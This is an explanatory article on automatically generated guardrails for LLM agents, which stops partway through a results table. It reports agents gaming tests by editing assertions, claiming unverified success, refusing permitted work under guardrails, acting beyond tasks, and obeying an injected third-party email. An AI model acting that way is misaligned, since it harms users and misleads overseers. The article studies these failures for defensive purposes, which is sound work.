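# Automatically generated guardrails for LLM agents: whether they remove failures, and what they cost in capability

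## Agents, failures and guardrails

A guardrail for an LLM agent is a rule or program outside the language model that is meant to prevent a particular class of the agent's failures. Engineers have mostly written guardrails by hand, but in 2025 and 2026 several research groups began having language models write them from records of failed runs, error messages or written policies. A *generated guardrail* may be a plain-language warning or code that stops an action. Whether it removes the failure and how much useful work it hinders are separate questions, and a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other.

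A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text. An *agent* runs an LLM in a loop with tools. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's role as selecting and ordering tool calls. A *tool call* is a request for one action, such as reading a record, running a command or changing a booking. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns a result. The model reads the result, then produces either another tool call or a message to the user.

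### One run of a booking agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, using a simulated customer, a database, a set of tools and a policy document for a shop or an airline. The following run is invented but closely follows that setting.

An airline gives its agent a policy and four tools, which read a customer profile, read a reservation, search for flights and change the flights on a reservation. The policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before it does anything with a booking. A customer gives a reservation number and asks to move a Friday flight to Saturday. The agent reads the reservation, searches Saturday's flights and offers one at 10:15. When the customer agrees, the agent calls the tool that changes flights, the database accepts the change, and the agent reports that the new flight is in place. The agent never confirmed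 the customer's identity, so anyone who had found the reservation number on a discarded boarding pass could have moved the flight.

The *trace* is the full record of such a run: the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, write it as a sequence of pairs,

$$\text{trace} = \langle(\text{instruction}_i,\ \text{execution}_i)\rangle_{i=1}^{N},$$

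where each execution is itself a sequence of triples (response, action, result). The booking run has N = 2. The first instruction, to move the flight, leads to two tool calls and an offer; the second, the customer's yes, leads to one tool call and a closing message. Dai and Wang also keep the arguments of each call and whatever the call changed, so that a rule can take account of the circumstances in which the agent went wrong.

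Nothing in this trace looks like an error. Every tool returned a normal result, and if the customer did own the reservation, the final database is correct. Yao and colleagues score a run by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent's replies contain the required information. They caution that a full score does not prove compliance, since an agent can process a return correctly without asking the customer to confirm it.

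*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) classes this failure as an authentication bypass, along with opening an account on the strength of a name alone and accepting weak identification. Under the scheme Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *GuardianAgentBench*, it would count as a missing required tool call, like creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. The second label is more useful for writing a rule. Changing a flight is acceptable in itself and was a violation here because an earlier step was missing, so the rule has to detect that the step is missing.

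### What a guardrail adds

The airline could fine-tune the model, which means training it further. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour on every task. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoHarness* that fine-tuning the largest models is slow and expensive and can damage other abilities, such as following instructions. The airline could instead take away the agent's flight-changing tool. That would certainly stop unverified changes, but it would also stop the agent from making legitimate ones.

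A guardrail adds a condition on an agent's actions without changing its weights or tools. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives a banking example in which an agent has permission to use the transfer tool but proposes an amount above the policy's limit. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) expresses the general idea as a function $\mathcal{E}(\tau_i, a_i)$ that evaluates the planned action $a_i$ together with the run so far, $\tau_i$. A list of permitted tools depends only on $a_i$, but the booking rule also needs $\tau_i$ because the same call is right only after an identity check.

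The word "guardrail" also has an older, looser use, for filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs. One example is Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that an agent with tools needs checks on the state of the run, the arguments of each call and the call's later effects. A filter like Llama Guard would pass every message in the booking run, because they are all polite.

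### Advice to the agent, or a check on its actions

An *instruction-level guardrail* is text in the agent's context, the material that the model reads before it produces its next output. For the airline, it might tell the agent to look up the customer by email address and confirm that the profile owns the reservation before changing a booking. The agent can ignore this text. *How Claude remembers your project*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes the instruction files that users write as context rather than enforced configuration, with no guarantee of strict compliance. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) adds that a model may fail to follow a rule in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions inside a file that the agent reads.

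An *enforced guardrail* checks a proposed action and can stop it before it runs, whatever the model has produced. In the rule language of Wang and colleagues the airline's condition could look like this:

```
rule @verify_before_change
trigger change_flights
check !owner_verified
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, the check is the condition under which it applies, and the last instruction is the response, which could also be a request for a person's approval. These five lines are easier to write than `owner_verified`, which a person or a model still has to supply. It is a small program that searches the run for a successful profile lookup and compares that profile with the reservation's owner.

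An enforced guardrail can still rely on a language model. Claude Code offers hooks, which are checks that run automatically on fixed events such as a tool call, but users can write each check either as ordinary code or as a prompt that asks a model to judge. Research systems vary in the same way. *NOMOS* (2026) compares systems that enforce policies on agents and notes that some consult a model at every check. *VeriGuard* (2025) combines code and a model. Its generated Python function decides whether to allow or deny an action, but a model first extracts the relevant values from the agent's data. If the model extracts the wrong customer ID, the function will approve the wrong change even if its code is correct.

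When a guardrail acts matters as much as how forcefully it acts. Guardrail text can enter the agent's context before it plans anything, either at the start of the session or, as in Dai and Wang's design, when the type of work calls for it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes enforcement at this early stage too, with input guardrails that block a request before the main model runs, though in a chain of several agents they run only for the first. TRIAD, the framework in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), acts slightly later. A second model reviews the agent's plan and can send it back for revision before any tool runs.

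The natural place for an enforced check against the booking failure is just before the tool call, when the tool, its arguments and the history of the run are all available and nothing has changed yet. Naik and colleagues intercept calls there and let each one pass, block it, or return corrective feedback to the agent. A hook in Claude Code can do much the same. In an example from Anthropic's guide to hooks, a script blocks an edit to a protected file and passes the reason back to the model. Checks can also run after the tool returns its result, and OpenAI supports these on the same tools that it checks beforehand. By then the Saturday flight is already in the database, so a late check can withhold the result from the agent, end the run or alert somebody, but it cannot prevent the change.

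### Where generated rules come from

Recorded failures are one source of guardrails. A person or a model finds the point in a trace where the agent went wrong, and a generator writes a rule from that finding for future runs. Dai and Wang start from traces that reviewers have already marked. The marking is essential for a case like the booking, where the run looks successful until somebody notices the missing lookup.

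Error messages from the environment need no reviewer. In the games that Lou and colleagues use, the environment rejects illegal moves, and a rejection shows that the checking code needs revision. But an environment only returns errors for rules it already enforces. Although using a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error in *τ-bench*, the environment does not enforce several of the airline's rules on changing and cancelling flights, and the agent's policy includes the warning "The API does not check these". A generator that learned only from error messages would never discover those rules, or the identity check in the invented run.

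A written policy can supply what the environment leaves out. *VeriGuard* takes a request in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending email to addresses outside the company, and generates a function that enforces it. But the function can be no better than the policy it is based on. In *τ-bench*, the shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer by email, or by name and postcode, even when the customer has already given a user ID. The airline's policy only requires the agent to obtain a user ID, so a function that faithfully enforced it would let through anyone who could enter one.

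Generating guardrails automatically is appealing mostly because it saves labour and time. Lou and colleagues call hand-made checks "brittle and labor-intensive", because every new game needs its own. Dai and Wang argue that hand-written rules for coding agents are hard to maintain, adapt poorly to new kinds of failure, and may restrict harmless work they aren't relevant to. Anthropic advises adding an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. To do this by hand, someone must notice the repetition, work out its cause and write the instruction, and the agent keeps making the mistake in the meantime. Claude Code already automates a limited form of this by saving notes for later sessions from users' corrections.

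Generating rules automatically saves the time needed to write them, but it may not reduce the time needed to check them, since no person has thought them through yet. This is probably one reason Wang and colleagues let users review and approve generated rules.

### Missed failures and false blocks

A guardrail can let a violation through (a *missed failure*) or, when enforced, stop an action that it should have allowed (a *false block*). *AgentPolicyForge* measures the two kinds of error separately, using the share of violating calls that a guard flags (its recall) and the share of compliant calls that it flags (its false-positive rate). These rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators.

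Suppose the airline's agent receives 1,000 requests to change a booking, and 20 come from people with no right to the reservation. An identity check that stops 90% of the improper changes and 5% of the proper ones would block 18 improper changes and 49 proper ones. The table compares this check with two extremes, using the simplifying assumption that a blocked customer gives up.

| Guardrail | Improper changes made | Proper changes made | False blocks |
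|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 980 | 0 |
| Identity check | 2 | 931 | 49 |
| Block every change | 0 | 0 | 980 |

Of the identity check's 67 blocks, 49 (73%) stopped customers who were entitled to the change. Improper requests are rare, so even a small error rate on proper requests produces more blocks than the real violations do. Whether preventing 18 intrusions justifies blocking 49 legitimate customers depends on how much an intrusion harms the airline.

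The bottom row has no violations, but it is also of no use, since an airline could get the same result by removing the tool. Real evaluations can reward the same behaviour less visibly. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which tests guardrails on simulated driving, describes a guardrail that can only halt the run as able to "cheat", because it ends the simulation before a failure can occur. A fall in failures therefore means little unless the evaluation also measures how much work the agent still completes on the same tasks.

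Counts of single calls also miss what an agent does after a block. After a false block, it might ask for the customer's email address, perform the lookup and try again, so that the booking is delayed by a minute but not lost. After a correct block, it might cancel the reservation and book a new one, still without checking who is asking, and the block would still count as a success for the guardrail on flight changes. Researchers therefore also score whole runs, measuring the share that finish the task without a violation (the safe success rate) and the share that finish it by breaking a rule (the unsafe success rate). Instruction-level guardrails cannot block calls, but they can lead to a similar error called over-refusal, where the agent itself turns down work that was permitted, safe and possible.

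Anyone deciding whether to install a generated guardrail needs to know how the generator turned its source into a rule, whether the guardrail removes the failure or only moves it to another tool, and how much legitimate work the agent no longer does.

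## Written rules learned from failed runs

Dai and Wang's AgentGuard turns failed runs of coding agents into written rules. Coding agents use tool calls to read files, edit them and run commands in a repository, the folder that holds a software project's source code, tests and settings. AgentGuard's rules are instruction-level guardrails, so they work only when the model follows them, unlike the blocking rules that other groups write after security incidents.

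In Dai and Wang's experiment, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share that finished the job properly rose by much less, from 21.7% to 35.0%. In almost a fifth of runs, the agent refused or dropped work it should have done.

### The failures behind the rules

The failed runs came from an earlier project by the two researchers and four others. *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) started from 400 problem reports that users of three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) filed on GitHub between July 2025 and January 2026. It reduced the reports to 47 workflow patterns and 128 troublesome actions. One pattern is to run a command, see it fail, change something small and run it again. One action is to save a result without overwriting an existing file. A language model then selected 647 pairs of pattern and action that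 made sense together and wrote a concrete task for each.

All the tasks take place in Click, an open-source Python project. In one task, the agent has to run some tests, save two reports, delete the first report and check that the second is still there. One agent deleted the first report, recreated it by running the tests again, and then tried to edit a test file that wasn't mentioned in the task.

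Dai and colleagues ran each task once on five combinations of agent and model. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 suspected failures, and two of the researchers examined each one and confirmed 642. They classed 134 as critical, 140 as failures to produce the expected result, and 368 as minor. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, the combination that AgentGuard was later tested on, produced 119 of the 642. Most failures were specific to one model. Haiku 4.5 and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had only nine in common, although both ran inside Claude Code. When the researchers reran the cases with critical failures, more than 90% failed again.

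### From a failed run to a rule

Each trace arrives with one action that reviewers have marked as abnormal. AgentGuard starts from that action and looks at the rest of the run, because an earlier instruction may still apply and the damage may only show later. It then writes a *finding* with five parts:

$$\text{finding} = (\text{context},\ \text{action},\ \text{outcome},\ \text{support},\ \text{stage}).$$

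Support is the evidence in the trace, such as an error message or a record of changed files. A general summary that the run went badly is not enough to produce a rule. From each finding AgentGuard drafts a rule, also with five parts:

$$r = (\text{When},\ \text{DoNot},\ \text{Unless},\ \text{Instead},\ \text{ApplyAt}).$$

Dai and Wang illustrate the conversion with an agent that has to fix a bug without changing the tests. A test runs a piece of the code and uses a line called an assertion to compare the result with the expected one. To add invented numbers to their example, suppose a shop's function should take 10% off a price of 100 but returns 100. The test expects 90, so it fails. The agent changes the assertion to expect 100, and the test passes even though the function still doesn't apply the discount.

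| Part of the finding | In the example | Field of the rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The instruction and the failed test | When | The task needs a source-code fix and the test exposes the bug |
| Action | Changing the assertion | DoNot | Change the assertion to get past the failure |
| Outcome | A weaker test, with the bug still there | Instead | Fix the code and rerun the test |
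| Stage | Changing the project and validating it | ApplyAt | Changing the project and validating it |
| Support | The instruction, the test output and the file changes | None | The evidence stays linked to the rule |
| None | | Unless | The task explicitly requires correcting the test |

The Unless field matters most when editing the test's assertion is the right action. Suppose the shop later raises the discount from 10% to 15% and asks the agent to update both the function and its test. Once the agent has changed the function, the function returns 85, and the old test fails because it still expects 90. Without the Unless field, the rule seems to apply, because there is source code to change and a test is failing. The agent may not edit the assertion and, under the Instead field, must fix the code and rerun the test. The quickest way to make the test pass is to restore the 10% discount,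 which follows the rule but undoes the change the shop asked for. A more cautious agent might stop and report that it cannot finish, which would be over-refusal.

Such test edits are a normal part of programming. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) is based on the premise that new or updated tests should follow a change in the code. The example rule could still prevent these edits, because its exception applies only if the task explicitly asks for a test edit. If a user requests the 15% discount without mentioning the test, the agent could leave the outdated assertion unchanged. The rules that Dai and Wang used have more precise triggers and exceptions than the example, so they may handle this case better.

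It is also unclear how AgentGuard would arrive at good exceptions to its rules. It learns only from failed runs, which show an action in circumstances where it was wrong, but an exception has to describe circumstances where the action would be right. Whatever writes the rule must infer those from the task's wording or from general knowledge of programming. Dai and Wang require that rules not interfere with legitimate work, but they don't report testing the draft rules on successful runs. The exceptions, which protect ordinary work, are therefore probably the part of the rule with the least evidence behind it.

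### Merging the rules and choosing which to load

Writing one rule per finding would give the agent hundreds of overlapping rules, so AgentGuard merges them. If two rules forbid the same action at the same stage, under compatible conditions, and recommend the same response, it keeps one and pools their evidence. It replaces a narrow rule with a broad one only if the broad rule covers the same cases without forbidding anything extra, and it keeps the narrow rule's exceptions. If rules recommend different responses to what looks like the same action, AgentGuard keeps them separate or narrows their conditions.

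*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a real conflict of this sort. One rule required the agent to release every resource it had opened, while another prohibited it from releasing network clients that a framework managed. Aggarwal and Ghalaty resolved the conflict by narrowing the first rule, which is much the same as adding an Unless field.

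AgentGuard's 461 findings became 15 guardrails, about 31 findings for each. The conditions for merging are so strict that it's unlikely every guardrail is a single five-field rule. Dai and Wang describe the guardrails as having specific preconditions, exceptions, evidence requirements and multi-step responses, so each one is probably closer to a short set of instructions. They call the process automatic but don't name the model or program that wrote the findings and rules, or say how much people edited the results, so it's unclear how much labour the method saves.

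AgentGuard stores the guardrails as skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. The agent first follows a main skill to identify the kind of work it is about to do, then loads the detailed guardrails for that work. This keeps the prompt shorter and free of rules irrelevant to the task.

| Kind of work | Number of guardrails | One of them, in brief |
|---|---|---|
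| Understanding the project and finding paths | 2 | Check that a path is the right one; don't invent a substitute |
| Running commands and recovering from errors | 3 | Diagnose a failed command before making one limited correction |
| Changing the project | 5 | Don't weaken a failing check unless the task includes changing it |
| Changing files and outside systems | 2 | Preview exactly which files a change will affect |
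| Producing files and reports | 3 | Check the work before claiming that it is complete |

In the discount example, the agent would choose the entry for changing the project and load the guardrail on tests when it considered editing the assertion. An agent that misjudges what kind of work it is doing may never load the rule it needs.

### The experiment

The 642 failures came from 382 tasks. Dai and Wang used 461 traces from 282 of the tasks to write the rules, and kept the other 100 tasks for testing. They describe each task as a workflow of several steps with one deliberate problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or command, or an ambiguous instruction. A good agent recognises the problem and refuses, asks for clarification or reports that something is missing. It also finishes whatever legitimate work is still possible.

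Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each test task three times without the rules and three times with them, for 600 runs in total. Each run started in a fresh container with the same copy of Click, and the agent had the same tools and permissions in both conditions.

Three reviewers then read all 600 traces independently and settled their disagreements together. They counted a run as abnormal if any action went beyond the task, damaged the repository or its environment, handled an error unsafely or led to an unsupported claim. A fully successful run had no abnormal action, dealt correctly with the deliberate problem and completed all the legitimate work that remained safe and possible. The share of fully successful runs is a strict version of the safe success rate.

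| Outcome | Without the rules (300 runs) | With the rules (300 runs) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 207 (69.0%) | 80 (26.7%) | −42.3 (−51.7 to −33.0) |
| Deliberate problem handled correctly | 75 (25.0%) | 188 (62.7%) | +37.7 (+28.3 to +47.0) |
| All legitimate work completed | 147 (49.0%) | 126 (42.0%) | −7.0 (−17.0 to +3.0) |
| Over-refusal | 0 (0%) | 58 (19.3%) | +19.3 (+12.7 to +26.7) |
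| Full success | 65 (21.7%) | 105 (35.0%) | +13.3 (+5.3 to +21.7) |

Three runs of the same task tend to go the same way, so 300 runs carry less information than 300 different tasks would. To account for this, Dai and Wang calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random and computing the difference each time.

The fall in abnormal behaviour is large even at the cautious end of its interval, but most of the runs that stopped being abnormal did not become successes. With the rules, there were 127 fewer abnormal runs and only 40 more fully successful ones. The other 87 joined a middle group, which grew from 28 runs to 115. In these runs, the agent did nothing abnormal but mishandled the deliberate problem or left possible work undone. This is usually better than damaging the repository, but someone still has to finish the work.

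### How much legitimate work the agent lost

Dai and Wang interpret the seven-point drop in completed legitimate work as "no evidence of a systematic reduction", because the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.199). But the loss could still be large, since the interval includes a drop of 17 points, about a third of what the agent completed without the rules. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, used a better approach to test a rules file for coding agents. He set in advance the largest loss he would accept, five percentage points on his hidden tests. AgentGuard's result would be inconclusive under that standard.

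The over-refusals are stronger evidence of a cost. There were none without the rules and 58 with them, and the interval is well clear of zero. The net loss of completed work was only 21 runs because the rules also seem to have prevented some losses. Without the rules, 153 runs failed to complete the legitimate work, none of them through over-refusal. With the rules the number was 174, and taking away the 58 over-refusals leaves 116. So the agent lost less work for other reasons and more because it gave up unnecessarily. (Both totals include any runs in which no legitimate work was possible once the problem step was out of the way, since Dai and Wang count these as not completed.)

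Without the rules, 147 runs completed the requested work, but at most 65 of them were fully successful. In at least 82, the agent also behaved abnormally or mishandled the deliberate problem. With the rules, 126 runs completed the work, and at least 21 of them had such a failure. A team that checked only whether the work was done would conclude that the rules made the agent worse, and would miss most of the improvement.

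The rules only slightly increased the average cost per run, from 15.8 to 16.2 cents, and the average time, from 93 to 97 seconds. These averages may understate the overhead, because runs cost less when the agent gives up early. The cost per fully successful run still fell from about 73 cents to 46, because more runs fully succeeded.

### Which failures the rules removed

Dai and Wang also compared the two conditions task by task.

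| | Abnormal with the rules | Not abnormal with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal without the rules** | 33 tasks | 41 tasks |
| **Not abnormal without the rules** | 3 tasks | 23 tasks |

The contrast between 41 and 3 is good evidence that the rules prevented far more abnormal behaviour than they caused, but 33 of the 74 originally abnormal tasks remained abnormal. Dai and Wang don't state how many of a task's three runs had to be abnormal for the task to count as abnormal. If one was enough, a task that improved from three abnormal runs to one would still be among the 33, and the table would understate the improvement.

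The count of 33 could also overstate how many of the original faults persisted, since one fault may have replaced another. For example, an agent that reads the rule against changing a failing assertion might instead delete the whole test, or report that the test passed without running it. The task would still be abnormal and count among the 33, even though the original fault is gone and the new one may be worse. Telling these cases apart would require a label for each fault in each run. The reviewers had the evidence to assign these labels, including the commands and the changed files, but the published table gives only the status of each task.

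The reviewers also judged how the rules had affected the 300 runs that used them. They credited the rules with preventing an abnormal action in 129 runs. In 100 of these, the agent lost no legitimate work as a result. The other 29 are relocated failures, because the rules prevented the abnormal action but made the agent lose legitimate work. The reviewers saw no effect in 139 runs. In the remaining 32, the rules only did harm: they caused a loss of legitimate work in 25, an abnormal action in six and both in one.

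Dai and Wang argue that the 100 clean gains show the improvement cannot come only from refusing everything. This is convincing, and the rise in full successes supports it. But a run without lost work was not necessarily successful, only one where the rules did not stop the agent from doing work it would otherwise have done. Full successes rose by only 40, so many of those 100 jobs probably stayed unfinished, as they had been without the rules.

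The harm was concentrated in certain kinds of rule. Of the five groups of guardrails, the reviewers attributed the most adverse effects to those for reporting (29) and finding paths (27). They attributed the most benefits (120) to those for running commands and recovering from errors. Many of the reporting and path-finding rules tell the agent to verify something before it continues. An agent that can't complete the check may abandon the job, though Dai and Wang do not test this explanation.

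The reviewers who made all these judgements could see which runs had the rules, because the guardrail text appears in the trace. They agreed closely before discussing their differences (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.87 for the main outcomes and 0.81 for the effects of the rules). But this agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, since all the reviewers could have expected the rules to help.

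Reviewers also had a lot of room for judgement. In the original failure set, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 had 119 confirmed failures, which is at most 31% of the 382 tasks. On 100 of those tasks, the AgentGuard reviewers found abnormal behaviour in 69% of the runs without rules. This gap is probably partly because Dai and colleagues only examined runs that their automatic checks had flagged, whereas the later reviewers read every run. Even so, it suggests that the number of abnormal runs depends heavily on how people look for them. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the 42-point fall. It could more easily explain the gain in full success, because the lower end of that interval is five points.

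### Ordinary tasks, other projects and other warnings

Every one of the 100 test tasks contained a deliberate problem and had already caused at least one of the five combinations to fail. Most requests to coding agents are presumably not like this. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the rules would make an agent refuse a routine request. If one task in 20 contains such a problem and the rules raise full success on those tasks by 13.3 points, a loss of 0.7 points on the other 19 would cancel the gain in finished jobs. A loss that small could not be detected with 300 runs per condition. This calculation leaves out the damage that abnormal runs cause, and preventing that damage might justify the rules anyway. The 23 tasks that were never abnormal come closest to ordinary work, but Dai and Wang do not report over-refusals for them separately.

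The test tasks also closely resembled the ones that produced the rules. Dai and Wang made sure that no task was in both sets, so the rules couldn't just contain the answers. But all the tasks came from the same repository and the same 47 patterns and 128 actions. The 382 tasks average about eight per pattern and three per action, so most test tasks were probably similar to some of those used for the rules. For example, a missing command is one of the standard problems in these tasks, and one guardrail tells the agent to report an unsupported interface rather than invent a result. The experiment shows that such rules carry over to new combinations of familiar problems in Click, but not how well they would work in a project with different tools and conventions.

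The experiment tested the rules on only one model, Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might follow them better or need them less. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026) replayed old failures on a newer model, and three of the four tasks that the agent completed went well even without the fix. But most of the failures behind AgentGuard's rules came from other models, and the rules still helped Haiku 4.5, which is a mildly encouraging sign that they aren't specific to one model's mistakes.

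The most important missing comparison is with a different text of the same length. An agent may become more careful because it has read several pages of instructions, whatever they contain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found signs of this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 bug-fixing tasks. The agent solved 50.0% without a rules file and 63.8% with either expert-chosen rules or randomly picked rules files. The sample was small, and they measured solved bugs, not abnormal behaviour, so the result may not apply to AgentGuard. But Dai and Wang cite this study to support writing rules as prohibitions, and it is an equally good reason to test their rules against a general warning. Dhuri included a neutral file of equal length to make this kind of comparison.

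AgentGuard's content probably matters, because some of its rules closely match the problems in the tasks. The experiment cannot show how much, because the agent without AgentGuard received no warning at all. A page telling that agent to watch for unsafe or impossible requests, and to finish the rest of the job, might have achieved a good part of the improvement without anyone analysing 461 failures.

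## Blocking rules written after incidents and attack tests

Because an agent can ignore written advice, several research groups have used failures to write enforced guardrails instead. The wording of each rule then matters more, because the agent can't set aside a block that makes no sense for its current task. A carelessly written condition stops legitimate work whenever it holds.

### From an incident to a block

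*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) adapts the procedure that security teams follow after a breach: detect the incident, contain the damage, repair what they can and prevent a repeat. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to organise a project folder and report on the system's configuration. While collecting system files for the report, the agent copies `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Linux machine, into a temporary folder inside the project. The request wasn't dangerous, but the account list is now in an unprotected folder.

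After each tool call, AIR looks up the incident rules for the tool the agent just used. The relevant rule here applies to Python code and describes the incident in ordinary language, as a sensitive file in an unprotected folder. The agent itself inspects the folder and judges whether the description fits. If it does, the agent follows the rule's repair instructions by deleting the copy, checking for other exposed files and abandoning the original task. When Xiao and colleagues removed the repair instructions and left the agent to work out its own repair, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for a simulated household robot and from 98% to 77% for an agent that uses a web browser.

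AIR then has the agent write a guardrail based on its plan, the tool call, the state of the environment and the description of the incident. This took 36 to 94 seconds on average, depending on the type of agent. In the copied-file example from Xiao and colleagues, the rule applies whenever the agent is about to run Python and blocks the call if the "plan suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders".

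From then on, AIR compares every plan with this rule before any tool runs. The agent cannot override a block, but it interprets the written rule itself to decide whether the block applies. The check also works only if the plan mentions copying the file. A plan to "gather configuration details" might pass and still lead to code that copies it.

### How far to generalise from one copied file

Xiao and colleagues consider the rule suitably limited, because the agent can still copy non-sensitive project files. But agents also have good reasons to copy system files. Taken literally, the rule would stop an agent from:

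- backing up a server's settings to the user's folder before an upgrade;
- copying a web server's configuration into a project so that a developer can edit a draft;
- saving an error log from a system folder to attach to a bug report;
- copying the system's public security certificates into a project that needs them;
- starting a new settings file from the sample that a program installed.

Some of these files could contain secrets, and the original incident description required the file to be sensitive and the folder to be unprotected. The generated rule dropped both conditions and kept only the direction of the copy. It also has no equivalent of the Unless field in Dai and Wang's rules, so it makes no exception for a user who explicitly asks for a backup. The model may still allow an obvious backup, but the user then depends on the model not applying the rule as written.

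The rule is also too narrow in places. It doesn't cover an agent that copies a private key from the user's own folder to a shared one, because neither folder is a system directory. It also doesn't clearly cover an agent that reads the account list and pastes it into the report. That would be a relocated failure, since the agent would leak the same information without copying a file.

The rule could have been written at several levels of generality:

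| The guardrail blocks | What it would miss | Legitimate work it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Copying `/etc/passwd` into that temporary folder | The same copy to any other folder | Almost none |
| Copying sensitive files into unprotected folders | Files that the model wrongly considers harmless | Copies that the user has approved |
| Copying system files into user folders (AIR's rule) | Sensitive files from anywhere else | Backups, logs, certificates and drafts |
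| Any use of system directories | Leaks of data stored elsewhere | Most system administration, including the requested report |

A single incident can't show which of these is right. One option is to generalise from the cause of the failure instead of the action. In an example from *ALRPHFS* (2025), a stranger's email asks an agent to give a guest permanent access to a smart lock, and the agent complies. The pattern extracted from this failure describes following a third party's instructions to grant unauthorised access, and doesn't mention locks. The owner can therefore still let a guest in, while a similar email about a bank account should trigger the guardrail. However, every check becomes harder, because the guardrail has to determine who wanted the action.

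Another option is to collect examples of safe work and let them limit the rule. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, start from hand-written rules and a set of traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. An unsafe trace that the rules miss is a reason to widen them, and a safe trace that they flag is a reason to add an exception. A rule about deleting files could develop like this, where $e$ is one event in the trace:

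$$
\begin{aligned}
r_0(e) &= \text{destructive}(e)\\
r_1(e) &= \text{destructive}(e) \land \neg\,\text{temporary}(e)\\
r_2(e) &= r_1(e) \lor \text{rmtree}(e)
\end{aligned}
$$

The original rule, $r_0$, flags every destructive command. After false alarms when agents delete temporary files, $r_1$ exempts those deletions. Then an unsafe trace gets through because it deletes a folder with a different Python function, `rmtree`, so $r_2$ flags that function as well. But the exemption doesn't extend to the added condition, so the next agent that uses `rmtree` to clear a temporary folder will cause a false alarm, and the rule will need another exception.

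A solver chooses these edits by looking for the smallest combination of conditions that separates the missed traces from the wrongly flagged ones. AutoSpec keeps an edit only if it improves the score on the labelled traces. It can use only conditions that somebody has already programmed, between 16 and 24 for each type of agent. To repair AIR's copying rule, AutoSpec would need a labelled example of a legitimate backup and a condition that detects one.

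On traces from coding agents, the revised rules reduced false alarms from 31 to 2 and missed violations from 1 to 0. The household robot's original rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 violations, while the revised rules missed 3 and raised 4 false alarms. More examples can therefore make a rule stricter or looser, depending on the mistakes in the original.

The method probably performs worse than these figures suggest. Ma and colleagues present them as results on held-out traces, but the household figures cover all 52 unsafe traces in that dataset, so some of those traces probably helped shape the rules. For the coding agents, a model wrote the safe examples with instructions to avoid the conditions that the rules use, which makes them easier to separate from unsafe examples than everyday work would be.

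Guards do seem to make many of their mistakes on everyday work with powerful tools. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a model trained to judge tool calls before they run, and includes a manual analysis of 307 safe cases that the model wrongly flagged. In 134 of them (43.6%), the agent was using a sensitive tool harmlessly. Backing up a server's settings fits that description.

### What AIR's eradication rate measures

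Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents running GPT-5: a coding agent, a simulated household robot and a web-browsing agent. The tasks came from safety benchmarks and were designed to lead to harm, for example by telling the robot to put a fork in the microwave. GPT-5 refused some tasks and could not do others, so the results cover only those that led to an incident.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Counted as eradicated | Harmless tasks tested |
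|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 | 567 | 542 | 535 (94%) | 0 |
| Household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 | 138 (97%) | 50 |
| Web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 (91%) | 35 |

An incident counts as eradicated if AIR produces a guardrail that "prevents the same incident in future runs". Xiao and colleagues judged this separately for each task, and had people decide whether an incident had occurred. They do not report how many times they repeated each task, or whether they changed its wording or files. The rates above 90% therefore measure how often AIR prevented a known incident from recurring, which is much easier than preventing a similar one in a new task.

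In the detailed results, AIR is listed as having detected 19 incidents of a programming mistake called a missing default case but eradicated 25. AIR writes a guardrail only after it detects an incident, so either rules from other tasks eradicated the other six or the labels contain errors.

People also wrote the incident rules for this experiment, using the risk descriptions supplied with the benchmarks, so AIR already had a list of what could go wrong when it generated the guardrails. In a further test, GPT-5 wrote the incident rules from three examples and some sample tasks. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that missed other dangerous objects. Others were too vague, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire.

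The reported eradication rates with GPT-5's incident rules were still about 90% for all three agents. But the percentages only correspond to whole numbers of runs if Xiao and colleagues counted all incidents for the coding agent and only the incidents AIR detected for the robot and the browser agent. When the undetected incidents are included, eradication falls to 87% for the robot and 80% for the browser agent. Having a model write the incident rules therefore reduces protection more than the published figures show.

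Xiao and colleagues also tested whether guardrails could protect against incidents in other tasks. They sampled 100 tasks each for the coding agent and the robot and 50 for the browser agent, and ran the same tasks in three rounds. The first round had no guardrails. AIR then wrote guardrails based on the incidents, and could add or revise them after each later incident.

| Agent | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final number of guardrails |
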